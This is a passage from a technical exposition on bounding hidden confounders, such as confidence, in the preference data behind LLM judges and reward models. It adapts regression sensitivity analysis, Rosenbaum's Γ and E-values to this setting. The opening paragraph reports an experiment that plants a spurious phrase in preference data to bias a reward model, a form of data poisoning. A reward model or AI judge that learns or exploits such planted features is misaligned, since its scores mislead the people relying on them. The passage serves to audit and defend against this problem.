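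Yang and colleagues tested for length and for the same artificial phrase as in the RRM experiments. On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average score barely changed with response length, while the scores from other reward models fluctuated. They then added the phrase to 80 per cent of chosen and 20 per cent of rejected responses in a dialogue dataset. On held-out pairs where the phrase appeared at random, CausalRM was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than a version trained on clean data, compared with 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. This result is stronger than one would expect from the training objective alone. Yang and colleagues describe the phrase as sycophantic, but it doesn't agree with anything the user believes, so the experiment doesn't test how CausalRM handles flattery that depends on the prompt.

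## Bounding an unmeasured feature's influence in a regression

After correcting for length and formatting, an auditor of the running example may still worry that the judges were rewarding confidence, or a feature that nobody has thought of. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a feature would have to be to change the conclusion, but it can't settle whether the feature exists. Social scientists developed the version for ordinary regressions, and no published study appears to apply it to the preference pairs behind a reward model. The calculations about correctness and confidence below are therefore illustrations.

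### Omitted-variable bias

Take a set of preference pairs and label the two responses in each pair A and B at random. Let Y be 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. Let D be the difference in correctness: 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. X holds the differences in length and formatting, and Z is the difference in confidence, which nobody measured. The auditor would like to fit

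Y = ½ + τD + βX + γZ + ε

Here τ is the change in the chance of winning that goes with correctness when the other features are equal, β and γ are the same for X and Z, and ε is whatever remains. Without Z, the auditor can fit only

Y = ½ + τ_res D + β_res X + ε_res

To compare τ_res with τ, imagine predicting the confidence gap from the measured features: Z = δD + ψX + u. The remainder u is uncorrelated with D and X. Substituting this into the first equation gives

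Y = ½ + (τ + γδ)D + (β + γψ)X + (γu + ε)

Since the last bracket is uncorrelated with D and X, least squares without Z returns the coefficients in front of them. The omitted-variable bias is therefore

τ_res − τ = γδ

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe the bias from omitting a confounder as the confounder's impact times its imbalance. When the confounder is confidence, the impact γ is how much being more confident than the competing answer raises an answer's chance of winning. The imbalance δ is how much more confident correct answers are than incorrect ones of the same length and formatting.

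In the earlier example of a judge who cares only about confidence, γ is 0.23 and δ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Their product, about 0.12, equals the correct answer's entire lead over an even chance.

This regression has no separate quality term for each response, so it avoids the ambiguity that Xu and colleagues found in judge corrections. But without that term, everything else that makes a response good, such as clear writing, ends up in the remainder and can bias the estimate.

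### Measuring strength in shares of variance

Impact and imbalance work well for a confounder with natural units. In Cinelli and Hazlett's main example, people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of pro-peace attitudes. If the injured were also 25 percentage points more likely to live in the village centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to explain the whole difference. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

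Confidence has no natural unit, and doubling its scale would halve the impact and double the imbalance. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the bias using partial R², the share of the variance left over by other variables that a feature explains:

|bias| = √( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) · s_Y / s_D

- **R²_D** is the share of the variance in D left over after X that the hidden feature explains.
- **R²_Y** is the share of the variance in Y left over after D and X that the hidden feature explains.
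- **s_D** is the standard deviation of D after removing what X predicts.
- **s_Y** is the standard deviation of Y after removing what D and X predict.

The auditor gets s_Y and s_D from the data but has to assume values for the two R² terms. R²_Y can be at most 1, but R²_D / (1 − R²_D) grows without limit as the hidden feature gets closer to predicting correctness perfectly.

One more quantity makes the formula easy to use. The partial f of correctness is its t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) over the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom (roughly the number of pairs):

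f = t / √df

Its square is the variance in choices that correctness alone explains, relative to the variance it leaves unexplained. A hidden feature can bring the estimate to zero when R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) equals f². The robustness value, RV, is the solution when the two R² terms are equal. Setting RV² / (1 − RV) = f² gives

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

The bias formula still applies when the outcome is a choice between two responses, coded 0 or 1. Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, point out that the formula is a property of least squares, so it requires finite variances and no exact redundancy among the variables, but not a linear causal process. They also use signed correlations in place of R², which keeps the direction of the bias. An unmeasured feature that is positively correlated with correctness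 inflates the estimated effect of correctness if judges like the feature and reduces it if they dislike it.

### A worked example

Suppose the coefficient on correctness has a t-value of 10 with 10,000 degrees of freedom. Then f = 10/100 = 0.1, and

RV = ½ ( √(0.0001 + 0.04) − 0.01 ) ≈ 0.095

The robustness value is about 9.5 per cent. If half the pairs contain exactly one correct response, this corresponds to correct responses beating incorrect ones about 57 per cent of the time. The table gives other combinations that would bring the estimate to zero.

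| Share of leftover variance in correctness explained by the hidden feature | Share of leftover variance in choices it must also explain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |

A hidden feature that explains less than 9.5 per cent of both cannot account for the whole estimate. One that explains 9.5 per cent of each has a partial correlation of about 0.31 with each. The percentages can also describe several hidden features acting together, in which case the formula gives an upper limit on the bias.

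Auditors usually compare the 9.5 per cent figure with the strength of a measured feature such as length, because it is not large or small in itself. It is neither the probability that the finding is wrong nor a share of the pairs. A weaker hidden feature that explains 4.9 per cent of both would still halve the estimate. The calculation is appropriate only if the auditor would want to hold the hidden feature fixed, which is wrong for a mediator.

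An effect can be entirely spurious even when its robustness value is high. For the judge whose choices depend only on confidence, the regression of choices on correctness has a robustness value of 21 per cent, more than twice the figure above. Confidence explains only 10 per cent of the leftover variance in that judge's choices, but it explains 36 per cent of the variance in correctness, and together these associations are strong enough to account for the whole estimated effect.

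### What more data can change

An auditor may care less about bringing the estimate to zero than about making it statistically insignificant. For that, Cinelli and Hazlett subtract a margin for sampling error before calculating the robustness value:

f_limit = f − t* / √(df − 1)

The critical value t* is about 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. In the worked example f_limit is about 0.080, so the robustness value for the confidence limit is 7.7 per cent. Hidden features of that strength would make the interval just reach zero.

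The next table keeps the effect the same, with f at 0.1, and changes only the amount of data.

| Degrees of freedom | t-value | 95% margin, relative to the estimate | RV for the estimate | RV for the confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | ±62% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | ±20% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | ±2% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

The t-value grows with the square root of the sample, and dividing by √df cancels that growth. With more pairs, the link between correctness and winning can be measured more precisely, but confident answers remain just as common among the correct ones. The robustness value for the limit rises only because sampling error shrinks, and it never passes 9.5 per cent. A t-value of 100 here offers no more protection against confounding than a t-value of 3.2. Freidling and Zhao caution that, in calculations like the last column's, intervals that simply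 plug estimates into a sensitivity bound may not have their stated coverage. They recommend bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data.

The ordinary robustness value understates robustness when several people vote on each pair. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) considers data in which everyone in a group has the same value of D, as all the voters on one pair do. These voters read the same two responses, so a feature of the texts cannot explain their disagreement. The ordinary value still counts this disagreement as variance that a hidden feature might explain.

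Strezhnev's correction divides f by η, where η² is the share of the leftover variance in Y that lies between groups. In a survey study of sea-level rise and support for climate measures, η² was 0.32, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 per cent. If η² were 0.4 in the worked example, the robustness value would rise from 9.5 to 14.6 per cent. The auditor has to calculate f with ordinary standard errors, even if the reported interval uses larger ones that account for repeated votes.

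The auditor cannot estimate η² with a single vote per pair, but the same reasoning applies. If judges pick the better response 73 per cent of the time in every pair, nothing in the texts can explain more than about 21 per cent of the variance in choices. In that case, no feature could have the values in the top rows of the first table.

### When a Bradley-Terry coefficient moves without confounding

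Everything so far relies on least squares, but a Bradley-Terry model with added features is a logistic regression, as Yan (2025) notes in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*. In a logistic regression, adding a feature can change the coefficients of the other features even when it is unrelated to those features, a property called non-collapsibility.

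Suppose a judge compares two answers, giving one point for being correct and two for being more confident. Suppose also that, in pairs with one correct answer, the correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be the more confident. Confidence is then unrelated to correctness, so it cannot confound the estimated effect of correctness.

| More confident answer | Correct answer wins | Log-odds |
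|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 95.3% | 3 |
| The incorrect one | 26.9% | −1 |
| Either, half the time each | 61.1% | 0.45 |

A model that includes confidence recovers the true coefficient of 1 for correctness, midway between 3 and −1. A model without it fits only the average probability, 61.1 per cent, and returns 0.45. The coefficients differ because the sigmoid is curved, so the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds. Adding confidence therefore more than doubles the coefficient even though there was no confounding to remove, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that confidence had been masking a preference for correctness. Leaving out an unrelated feature only pulls the coefficient towards zero, so this effect can't explain why the odds in the Compar:IA regressions shrank as features were added.

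The effect of correctness on the probability of winning, by contrast, is the same whether or not confidence is included. With the responses labelled A and B at random, A wins 61.1 per cent of the time when A is correct and 38.9 per cent when B is correct, a gap of 22.2 points. When A is the more confident answer, the two figures are 95.3 and 73.1 per cent. When B is more confident, they are 26.9 and 4.7 per cent. The gap is 22.2 points in both cases.

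The simplest remedy is therefore the linear probability model, the least-squares regression of the 0-or-1 choice used above. It can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1 for lopsided pairs, and if the effect of correctness varies, its coefficient is a weighted average of those effects. The alternative is to keep a logistic or more flexible model, use it to predict each pair's outcome with the correctness of the two responses switched, and average the resulting differences in win probability.

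Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to leaderboards in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. One of their ranking scores is a model's average probability of beating the others, which machine learning can estimate without assuming a Bradley-Terry form. Their intervals assume that nothing unrecorded affects both which comparisons receive a label and which model wins. The method solves the changing-scale problem but does not address hidden confounding.

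### What OSCAR corrects

*OSCAR* (Order-aware Sensitivity Correction for AI Rankings; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much non-collapsibility can matter for AI judges. Some ranking methods give less weight to judges with low sensitivity, meaning those that respond weakly to differences in quality. A judge that strongly favours the first answer it reads will appear insensitive, even if it sees every pair in both orders.

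For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity is about 1 − d² times its true sensitivity, where d is its chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. If the judge picks the first 90 per cent of the time, d is 0.8 and its apparent sensitivity is only 36 per cent of the true value. The same formula applies to confidence in the demonstration above. Between two equally correct answers, the more confident one wins 88 per cent of the time, so d is 0.76 and the formula predicts a coefficient of 0.42, close to the actual 0.45.

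OSCAR gives each judge its own sensitivity and its own coefficients for position, difference in length, and whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. Liu and colleagues applied it to 65,208 judgements from four datasets. Accounting for position reduced log loss on unseen prompts by 14 to 23 per cent, while accounting for length or family alone reduced it much less. On the MT-Bench dataset, the adjustment moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes.

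OSCAR therefore handles more than order effects, but it corrects only recorded features and gives no bound for hidden ones. Liu and colleagues derive how any small omitted effect shifts the estimates. Using that result requires the omitted feature's coefficient and its relationship to the comparisons, and an auditor has neither for a hidden feature. In their simulations, a model that left out all three biases produced 95 per cent intervals that contained the true win probability 55.3 per cent of the time with 1,000 judgements but 36.3 per cent with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

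*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) presents a method with a formal guarantee for limiting the influence of biases that an evaluator can measure, but acknowledges that the guarantee can mislead if those measurements miss a larger source of bias.

### Bounds for machine-learning estimators

A straight-line adjustment for length is a crude one, given that reward models' scores flatten out for long responses. An auditor could instead let a machine-learning model adjust for the measured features in whatever way fits best. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend omitted-variable bias to such estimators. Write θ_s for the effect after adjusting for measured features and θ for the effect after adjusting for hidden ones too. Then

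|θ − θ_s| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · S

- **S** is a scaling factor that the auditor can estimate from the data.
- **C_Y** measures how much the hidden features improve predictions of the outcome. Its square is the share of leftover variance they explain.
- **C_D** measures how much the hidden features would change the part of the calculation that depends on predicting D.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the errors that leaving them out causes in the two parts.

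The auditor supplies upper limits for C_Y, C_D and ρ, which turns the equation into a bound. If correctness has the same effect in every pair but length and formatting can act in any way, C_D² is R²_D / (1 − R²_D) and S is s_Y / s_D. If ρ is also set to 1, the bound is again Cinelli and Hazlett's formula.

The theory also covers average differences in win probability. For pairs with exactly one correct response, let D be 1 if that response is A and 0 if it is B. The target is the average change in A's chance of winning when correctness moves from B to A. C_D² becomes the proportional gain in the average precision (one over the variance) with which the features predict which response is correct. Bounding C_D² restricts hidden features only on average, whereas the Γ approach to paired comparisons limits their largest effect on the odds.

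*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from Booking.com, explains that analysts usually set ρ to its maximum of 1 unless they have reason to assume less. This can be very cautious. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, a normally distributed hidden variable U affects the outcome directly, while U² determines the treatment. U explains all the leftover variance in both but causes no bias, because U and U² are uncorrelated.

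Suppose that correctness raises the chance of winning by 10 points after flexible adjustment, and that the leftover variance is 0.24 for choices and 0.20 for correctness. In the constant-effect version, S is √(0.24/0.20), or about 1.10. Hidden features that explain at most 5 per cent of each leftover variance could shift the estimate by up to 5.6 points, leaving an effect between 4.4 and 15.6 points. If the auditor can justify limiting ρ to 0.5, the range narrows to 7.2–12.8 points.

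Describing the responses in more detail can loosen the bound. Suppose the auditor adds many text features that predict correctness well but choices poorly, and the leftover variance in correctness falls from 0.20 to 0.05. S doubles to 2.19, and hidden features of the same relative strength could now shift the estimate by 11.2 points, enough to cancel it. Hidden features may have less left to explain after this change, but few comparable pairs remain, which is the problem Neubrander and colleagues identified.

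Other fields already use these bounds. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) found that an omitted confounder would have to explain about 74.8 per cent of the residual variance in both the treatment and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* is the closest published use for text. It adapts the bounds to the effect of a single text attribute on readers. It assumes that annotators receive texts at random, so the bias comes from whatever the numerical representation of the rest of the text leaves out. Richer representations predict readers' responses better, but they can inflate S by leaving few comparable texts. The experiments used data with known effects, including Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, but no preference pairs. Estimates with higher robustness values were generally closer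 to the true effects.

That robustness value, |θ_s| / S, is the largest product of C_Y and C_D for which the estimate's sign is not in doubt. It differs from Cinelli and Hazlett's. In the worked example with a t-value of 10, it would be 0.1, close to their 0.095, but for an effect with f = 2 it would be 2, compared with their 0.83.

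## Bounding an unmeasured feature's influence in paired comparisons

The regression bounds measure a hidden feature's strength in shares of variance. An older approach, which grew out of a dispute about smoking, uses ratios and odds. It needs no regression because it works directly on pairs of similar cases.

### Cornfield's argument

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* by working out how common such a factor would have to be to explain the difference.

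Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden factor raises the risk of cancer from p to p + d. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers have the factor, the ratio of their risks is

(p + d·s) / (p + d·n)

This ratio cannot exceed s/n, because the baseline risk p adds the same amount to the top and the bottom. So to produce a ninefold risk, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, recalls that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers. To explain that, a factor present in 2 per cent of non-smokers would have to be present in an impossible 120 per cent of heavy smokers. A rarer factor remains possible, and Cornfield and colleagues relied on their judgement that nobody could suggest a plausible one.

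Ratios this large are rare in preference data. A response that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons wins only 1.5 times as often as it loses, so a much weaker hidden feature could explain the preference for it.

### Rosenbaum's model for matched pairs

Paul Rosenbaum turned Cornfield's reasoning into a general method in 1987. A matched pair consists of two people with the same recorded characteristics, one of whom received a treatment. If no hidden difference affected who got it, each had an even chance. Rosenbaum's model lets hidden differences shift the odds by a factor of up to Γ. If π is the probability that the first person is the treated one, then

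1/(1 + Γ) ≤ π ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ)

A preference pair can fill the same role. The shared prompt matches the two responses, having the feature under study is the treatment, and winning is the outcome. Only pairs in which exactly one response has the feature are useful. Responses to the same prompt can still differ in length, so an auditor who wants to control for length should keep only pairs whose responses are similarly long. Otherwise, Γ must also account for length.

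The outcomes work differently, though. Two patients can both recover, and McNemar's test, the usual test for matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, ignores such pairs. *Extended Sensitivity Analysis for Heterogeneous Unmeasured Confounding* (2017) explains that only pairs with different outcomes contribute to it. In a preference pair without a tie, one response always wins and the other always loses, so every pair contributes. But neither response has an outcome of its own, and the null hypothesis therefore has to concern the pair:

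**In every pair, the judge would have chosen the same response if the feature had belonged to the other one.**

This is a sharp null hypothesis: it applies to every pair, not just to the average. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes Rosenbaum's approach as best suited to hypotheses of this kind. A judge who favoured correct answers on half the prompts and incorrect ones on the other half would violate the sharp null even if the average effect were zero.

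### What the odds mean for a text

Γ is easier to think of here as a limit on prediction, because correctness isn't assigned to answers the way a drug is assigned to patients. A doctor could have given the drug to either patient, but an answer could hardly swap correctness with its rival and remain the same answer. Suppose an observer knows that exactly one of two answers is correct, and knows every other relevant fact about them, such as their tone and who wrote them. Γ is the longest odds the observer could justify on which one is correct. If Γ is 1.5, the observer is never more than 60 per cent sure.

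Read this way, Γ can easily be large. Suppose a stronger model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and a weaker one 60 per cent, with independent errors. When exactly one is right, the odds that it is the stronger model are (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1. An auditor can remove that difference by comparing two answers from the same model, but other features are harder to handle. If correct physics answers nearly always include a derivation and incorrect ones rarely do, an observer who sees the derivations will be almost certain which answer is correct, and there is no useful limit on Γ. The auditor then has to decide whether the derivation is a mediator, in which case it shouldn't be among the facts revealed to the observer.

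The odds have a literal meaning only if a researcher decides at random which response gets the feature. Γ is then 1 by design.

For a graded feature such as length, *Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes* (2024) scales the permitted shift to the size of the difference between the two responses. If Γ is 1.2 per hundred words, for example, the limit for responses that differ by 300 words is 1.2³, or about 1.7.

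### A thousand pairs

No published study appears to apply Rosenbaum's bounds to preference pairs, so this example is hypothetical. An auditor has 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer was preferred in 600.

Under the null hypothesis, the judge would have made the same choice in each pair whichever response was correct, and the only random element is which response is correct. The correct response wins when it is the one the judge would have chosen anyway. Hidden features can raise the probability of this to at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The worst-case p-value is therefore the chance of 600 or more wins in 1,000 independent draws with this probability. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) defines the worst-case p-value as the largest p-value over all possible arrangements of the unmeasured confounders.

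| Γ | Worst-case chance that the correct answer wins | Expected wins | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 500 | below 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 545 | below 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 565 | 0.014 |
| 1.35 | 57.4% | 574 | 0.055 |
| 1.4 | 58.3% | 583 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 600 | 0.51 |

The result stops being significant at the one-sided 5 per cent level when Γ reaches about 1.35. At 1.5, hidden features alone would be expected to produce all 600 wins.

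More data would narrow the gap between these two limits. With 60,000 wins in 100,000 pairs, the result would remain significant up to a Γ of about 1.48, but no amount of data at this win rate could raise that limit above 1.5. Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020) give the general formula for this ceiling, called the design sensitivity, in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding*. They test the average effect instead of the sharp null, which gives almost the same limits in this example.

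The auditor can also bound the size of the effect. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer for its correctness in a share f of the pairs, and has a fixed favourite in the rest. If hidden features help correct answers as much as Γ allows, then

0.6 = f + (1 − f) · Γ/(1 + Γ)

With Γ at 1, f is 0.20. With Γ at 1.2, f falls to 0.12 if the hidden features favor correct answers and rises to 0.27 if they work against them. So, leaving sampling error aside, a Γ of 1.2 puts the effect of correctness on the chance of winning between 12 and 27 percentage points.

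Γ limits the bias in the worst pair, so it can exaggerate the overall bias. Suppose a hidden feature completely determines which answer is correct in 200 of 1,000 pairs, always in favour of the judge's favourite, and has no influence in the other 800. Γ is then infinite, but the correct answer wins only about 200 + 400 = 600 times, the same as if Γ were 1.5 in every pair. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) examines this difference between worst-case and average bias. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, develop a more general limit on average confounding. In their example, a normally distributed confounder typically has a modest influence, but that influence has no finite upper limit.

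### Splitting Γ into two associations

Γ describes only how strongly a hidden feature is associated with correctness. The worst case also assumes that the feature predicts the judge's choice perfectly, which few real features do. In 2009, Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed how to restate a single Γ as a pair of more moderate associations, which they called amplification.

Suppose that one answer in each pair is more confident than the other. Let F be the odds that the more confident answer is the correct one, and W the odds that it wins. Under the null hypothesis these two events are independent within the pair. The correct answer wins if the more confident answer is both correct and the winner, or if it is neither:

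P(correct answer wins) = (F·W + 1) / ((1 + F)(1 + W))

Converting this probability to odds gives

Γ = (F·W + 1) / (F + W)

With F = 2 and W = 4, Γ is 9/6, or 1.5. A confident tone that doubles the odds of being the correct answer and quadruples the odds of winning would therefore account for all 600 wins. Two factors of about 2.6 would also account for them, as would factors of 14 and 1.6. Each factor must exceed 1.5, however large the other is, which is a new form of Cornfield's condition.

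A Γ of 1.6 would explain the correct answers' 62 per cent win rate with the earlier judge, who cares only about confidence. Among the pairs where confidence differed, the more confident answer was correct with odds of 6 and won with odds of 2.7. Together, these odds give a Γ of about 2, which is more than enough to explain the result even though the answers in the other 30 per cent of pairs were equally confident. An auditor who ruled out any hidden feature that predicts correctness with odds as high as 6 would have wrongly cleared the judge.

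### The E-value

Epidemiologists more often report the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) measures a hidden confounder's links to the exposure and to the outcome as risk ratios. If the two links are equally strong, the E-value is the smallest risk ratio at which the confounder could explain away the result.

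The formula extends Cornfield's argument. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by R_D and is at most R_E times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. The factor distorts the comparison most when every exposed person has it and a share 1/R_E of unexposed people do. The risk ratio it then produces on its own is

R_D / (1 + (R_D − 1)/R_E) = R_E · R_D / (R_E + R_D − 1)

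Setting both R_E and R_D to E and the result to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0. The relevant solution is

E = RR + √( RR · (RR − 1) )

The E-value for the ninefold risk in the smoking studies is about 17.5. In the thousand pairs, correct answers won 60 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 40 per cent, so the risk ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. VanderWeele and colleagues also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. Here that E-value is about 1.98.

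But the formula treats responses as independent, like separate patients, whereas the win rates of two paired responses must sum to one. In the scenario behind the 2.37, all the correct answers are confident, and so are 42 per cent of the incorrect ones. Confident answers win 60 per cent of the time whether or not they are correct, and hesitant ones win 25 per cent. If both answers in a pair are confident, a 60 per cent win rate for the incorrect one leaves 40 per cent for the correct one. Under the null hypothesis, though, nothing separates the two answers and each should win half the time, so no judge could produce the win rates the scenario requires.

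It is also easy to put the wrong number into the E-value formula. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. Win rates of 60 and 40 per cent have an odds ratio of 2.25, whose square root is 1.5, so the E-value is again 2.37. But a Bradley-Terry model gives the odds of winning a pair, which are already 1.5 and don't need a square root. Mistakenly taking the square root of 1.5 gives an E-value of 1.75, and mistakenly entering 2.25 as a risk ratio gives 3.93. Rosenbaum's method avoids these problems because it treats the pair as the unit.

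### Objections to E-values

Critics make the more basic complaint that the E-value contains no information beyond the effect estimate. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* points out that it rises almost linearly with the estimate, and that no general rule can determine which values are too small. When Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four language models the details of published studies, three calculated all 11 E-values correctly. The models still disagreed about how to interpret them. For an E-value of 1.32, Claude judged that unmeasured confounding was "highly likely" to explain the result, while ChatGPT and Gemini judged it only possible.

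In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland examine two seemingly contradictory criticisms. Ioannidis and colleagues warned that dozens of modest confounders could together exceed even a large E-value. Greenland argued that a small E-value can be too pessimistic, because adjusting for measured confounders also removes some of the influence of related unmeasured ones.

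Sjölander and Greenland showed how both could be right, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They studied the link between anti-inflammatory drugs and later psychiatric diagnoses, and treated 14 measured characteristics as the complete set of confounders. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they took as the true value. Adjusting for none gave 1.24, a bias of 7 per cent, with an E-value of 1.79. The strengths of the 14 omitted confounders were 9.93 for exposure and 261 for the outcome, far above the E-value. They are so high because strength is defined by comparing the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however few people have them. A reader who compared these strengths with the E-value would conclude that confounding could easily explain the whole association, although it had barely changed the estimate.

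In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, a reply to another critical review, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that people can misuse the E-value. They note that the same review found that 52 of 69 comparable papers without an E-value did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. That is a good argument for doing some sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the E-value adds no new information. The same complaint applies to the Γ of 1.5 in the thousand pairs, which is just 600 divided by 400. Either figure is informative only if the auditor has some idea of how strong a real hidden feature could be.

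### From a ranking to a partial order

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, does not require matched pairs. It compares two probabilities of treatment: e(x), which depends only on recorded characteristics, and e(x, u), which also depends on hidden ones. Their odds may differ by a factor of at most Λ:

1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] / [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

An auditor could use this model for responses that people rated one at a time. Two responses with the same recorded features could depart from the expected odds in opposite directions, so the odds for one could be up to Λ² times the odds for the other. For a preference pair whose responses are labeled at random, the expected odds are even, and the limit is the same as Rosenbaum's with Γ = Λ.

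Under either model, the data give a range for each effect instead of a single value, which makes it harder to rank several options. Zhang and colleagues study this problem for treatment rules, which decide from recorded characteristics who should receive a treatment. In their definition, one rule dominates another at a given Γ if it has the better average outcome under every pattern of confounding that Γ allows. When Γ is 1, any two rules with different average outcomes can be ranked. At higher values there is only a partial order, because some pairs of rules rank differently under different permitted patterns. The comparison has to use the range for the difference between two rules' average outcomes, since any hidden confounding must be the same for both. Checking whether their separate ranges overlap would leave too many rules unranked.

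Zhang and colleagues applied this to a malaria programme in West Africa, using 1,560 matched pairs of treated and untreated people. They compared six rules, which treat the youngest 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the population. The table lists the rules that might still be the best, because the data did not show that any other rule dominated them.

| Γ | Rules that might still be the best |
|---|---|
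| 1 to 1.3 | Treat the youngest 60%, 80% or everyone |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | The above, or the youngest 40% |
| 3 to 4 | The above, or the youngest 20% |
| 6 | Any of the six, including treating nobody |

Treating only people under 20 was not among the best rules at Γ = 1. At Γ = 4, it still beat treating nobody, but treating everyone no longer did. The benefit was much larger for young children, so the evidence for treating the young could withstand more confounding.

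The same can happen with preferences. Suppose 350 of the thousand pairs concern mathematics, and the correct answer won 262 of those and 338 of the other 650. The finding for mathematics alone remains significant up to a Γ of about 2.4, compared with 1.35 for all the pairs, even though it uses only about a third of the data. An auditor who searches for such a subgroup should choose it on one part of the data and test it on another, much as Zhang and colleagues used half their pairs to plan their tests.

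Someone may have to choose even when a partial order doesn't identify a winner. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose the rule with the best worst case under the marginal sensitivity model. In data on a US job training programme, the usual method would have assigned nearly everyone to training. As they allowed for more confounding, their method increasingly favoured people with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a US preschool programme, the usual method would have enrolled no children, while theirs gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

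### Ranking models and responses

If a leaderboard pairs language models at random, we can conclude that voters prefer one model's answers to another's despite hidden confounding, but not necessarily that those answers are better. Suppose P beats Q in 55 per cent of votes, Q beats R in 60 per cent and P beats R in 65 per cent, giving odds of 1.22, 1.5 and 1.86. Suppose also that unrecorded differences in style could change the odds of winning any vote by a factor of up to K. K limits the effect on votes, so it differs from Γ, but it leads to a partial order in the same way.

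With K at 1.3, both P and Q still rank above R, but the order of P and Q is unknown. With K at 1.6, P still ranks above R, but Q could rank above P, between P and R, or below R. With K at 2, the order of every pair is unknown. On the usual rating scale, a K of 1.3 equals about 46 points, so if a leaderboard allowed for that much hidden style, a 30-point gap between two models would not be enough to tell which gave better answers.

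Similar reasoning applies to single responses. A factor of 1.5 in the odds corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 in a Bradley-Terry reward. If hidden features could account for that much of the difference between any two scores, then among responses scoring 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 1.9, any of the first three could be the best. Best-of-N sampling would still keep the one scoring 3.0, and if the three were equally good, hidden features alone would determine that choice.

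Rankings can still be accurate when confounding distorts every score. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) studied decisions about whether to require bail and found that an algorithm can often rank people accurately by their risk of missing trial even when hidden information biases its estimates of that risk. Likewise, if a reward model gives every response to a prompt the same undeserved bonus, their order doesn't change. A hidden feature can alter the ranking only to the extent that the responses differ in it, and two drafts from one model may differ in it much less than answers from two different models.

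## Judging how strong an unmeasured feature could be

To interpret a robustness value of 9.5 per cent or a Γ of 1.35, an auditor needs to judge whether a real feature, such as confidence, could be that strong. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, describes this judgement as one of the most challenging parts of a sensitivity analysis. The usual aid is benchmarking, which compares the possible strength of a hidden feature with that of a measured one.

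### Length as a yardstick

The auditor fits the regression with and without length and records how much variance length explains. Suppose length explains 4 per cent of the variance in correctness left over by the other measured features, and 2 per cent of the leftover variance in choices. The auditor then calculates how a hidden feature k times as strong as length would change the results. Here k is a ratio of shares of variance, so a feature four times as strong as length has only twice length's correlation with correctness and with choices.

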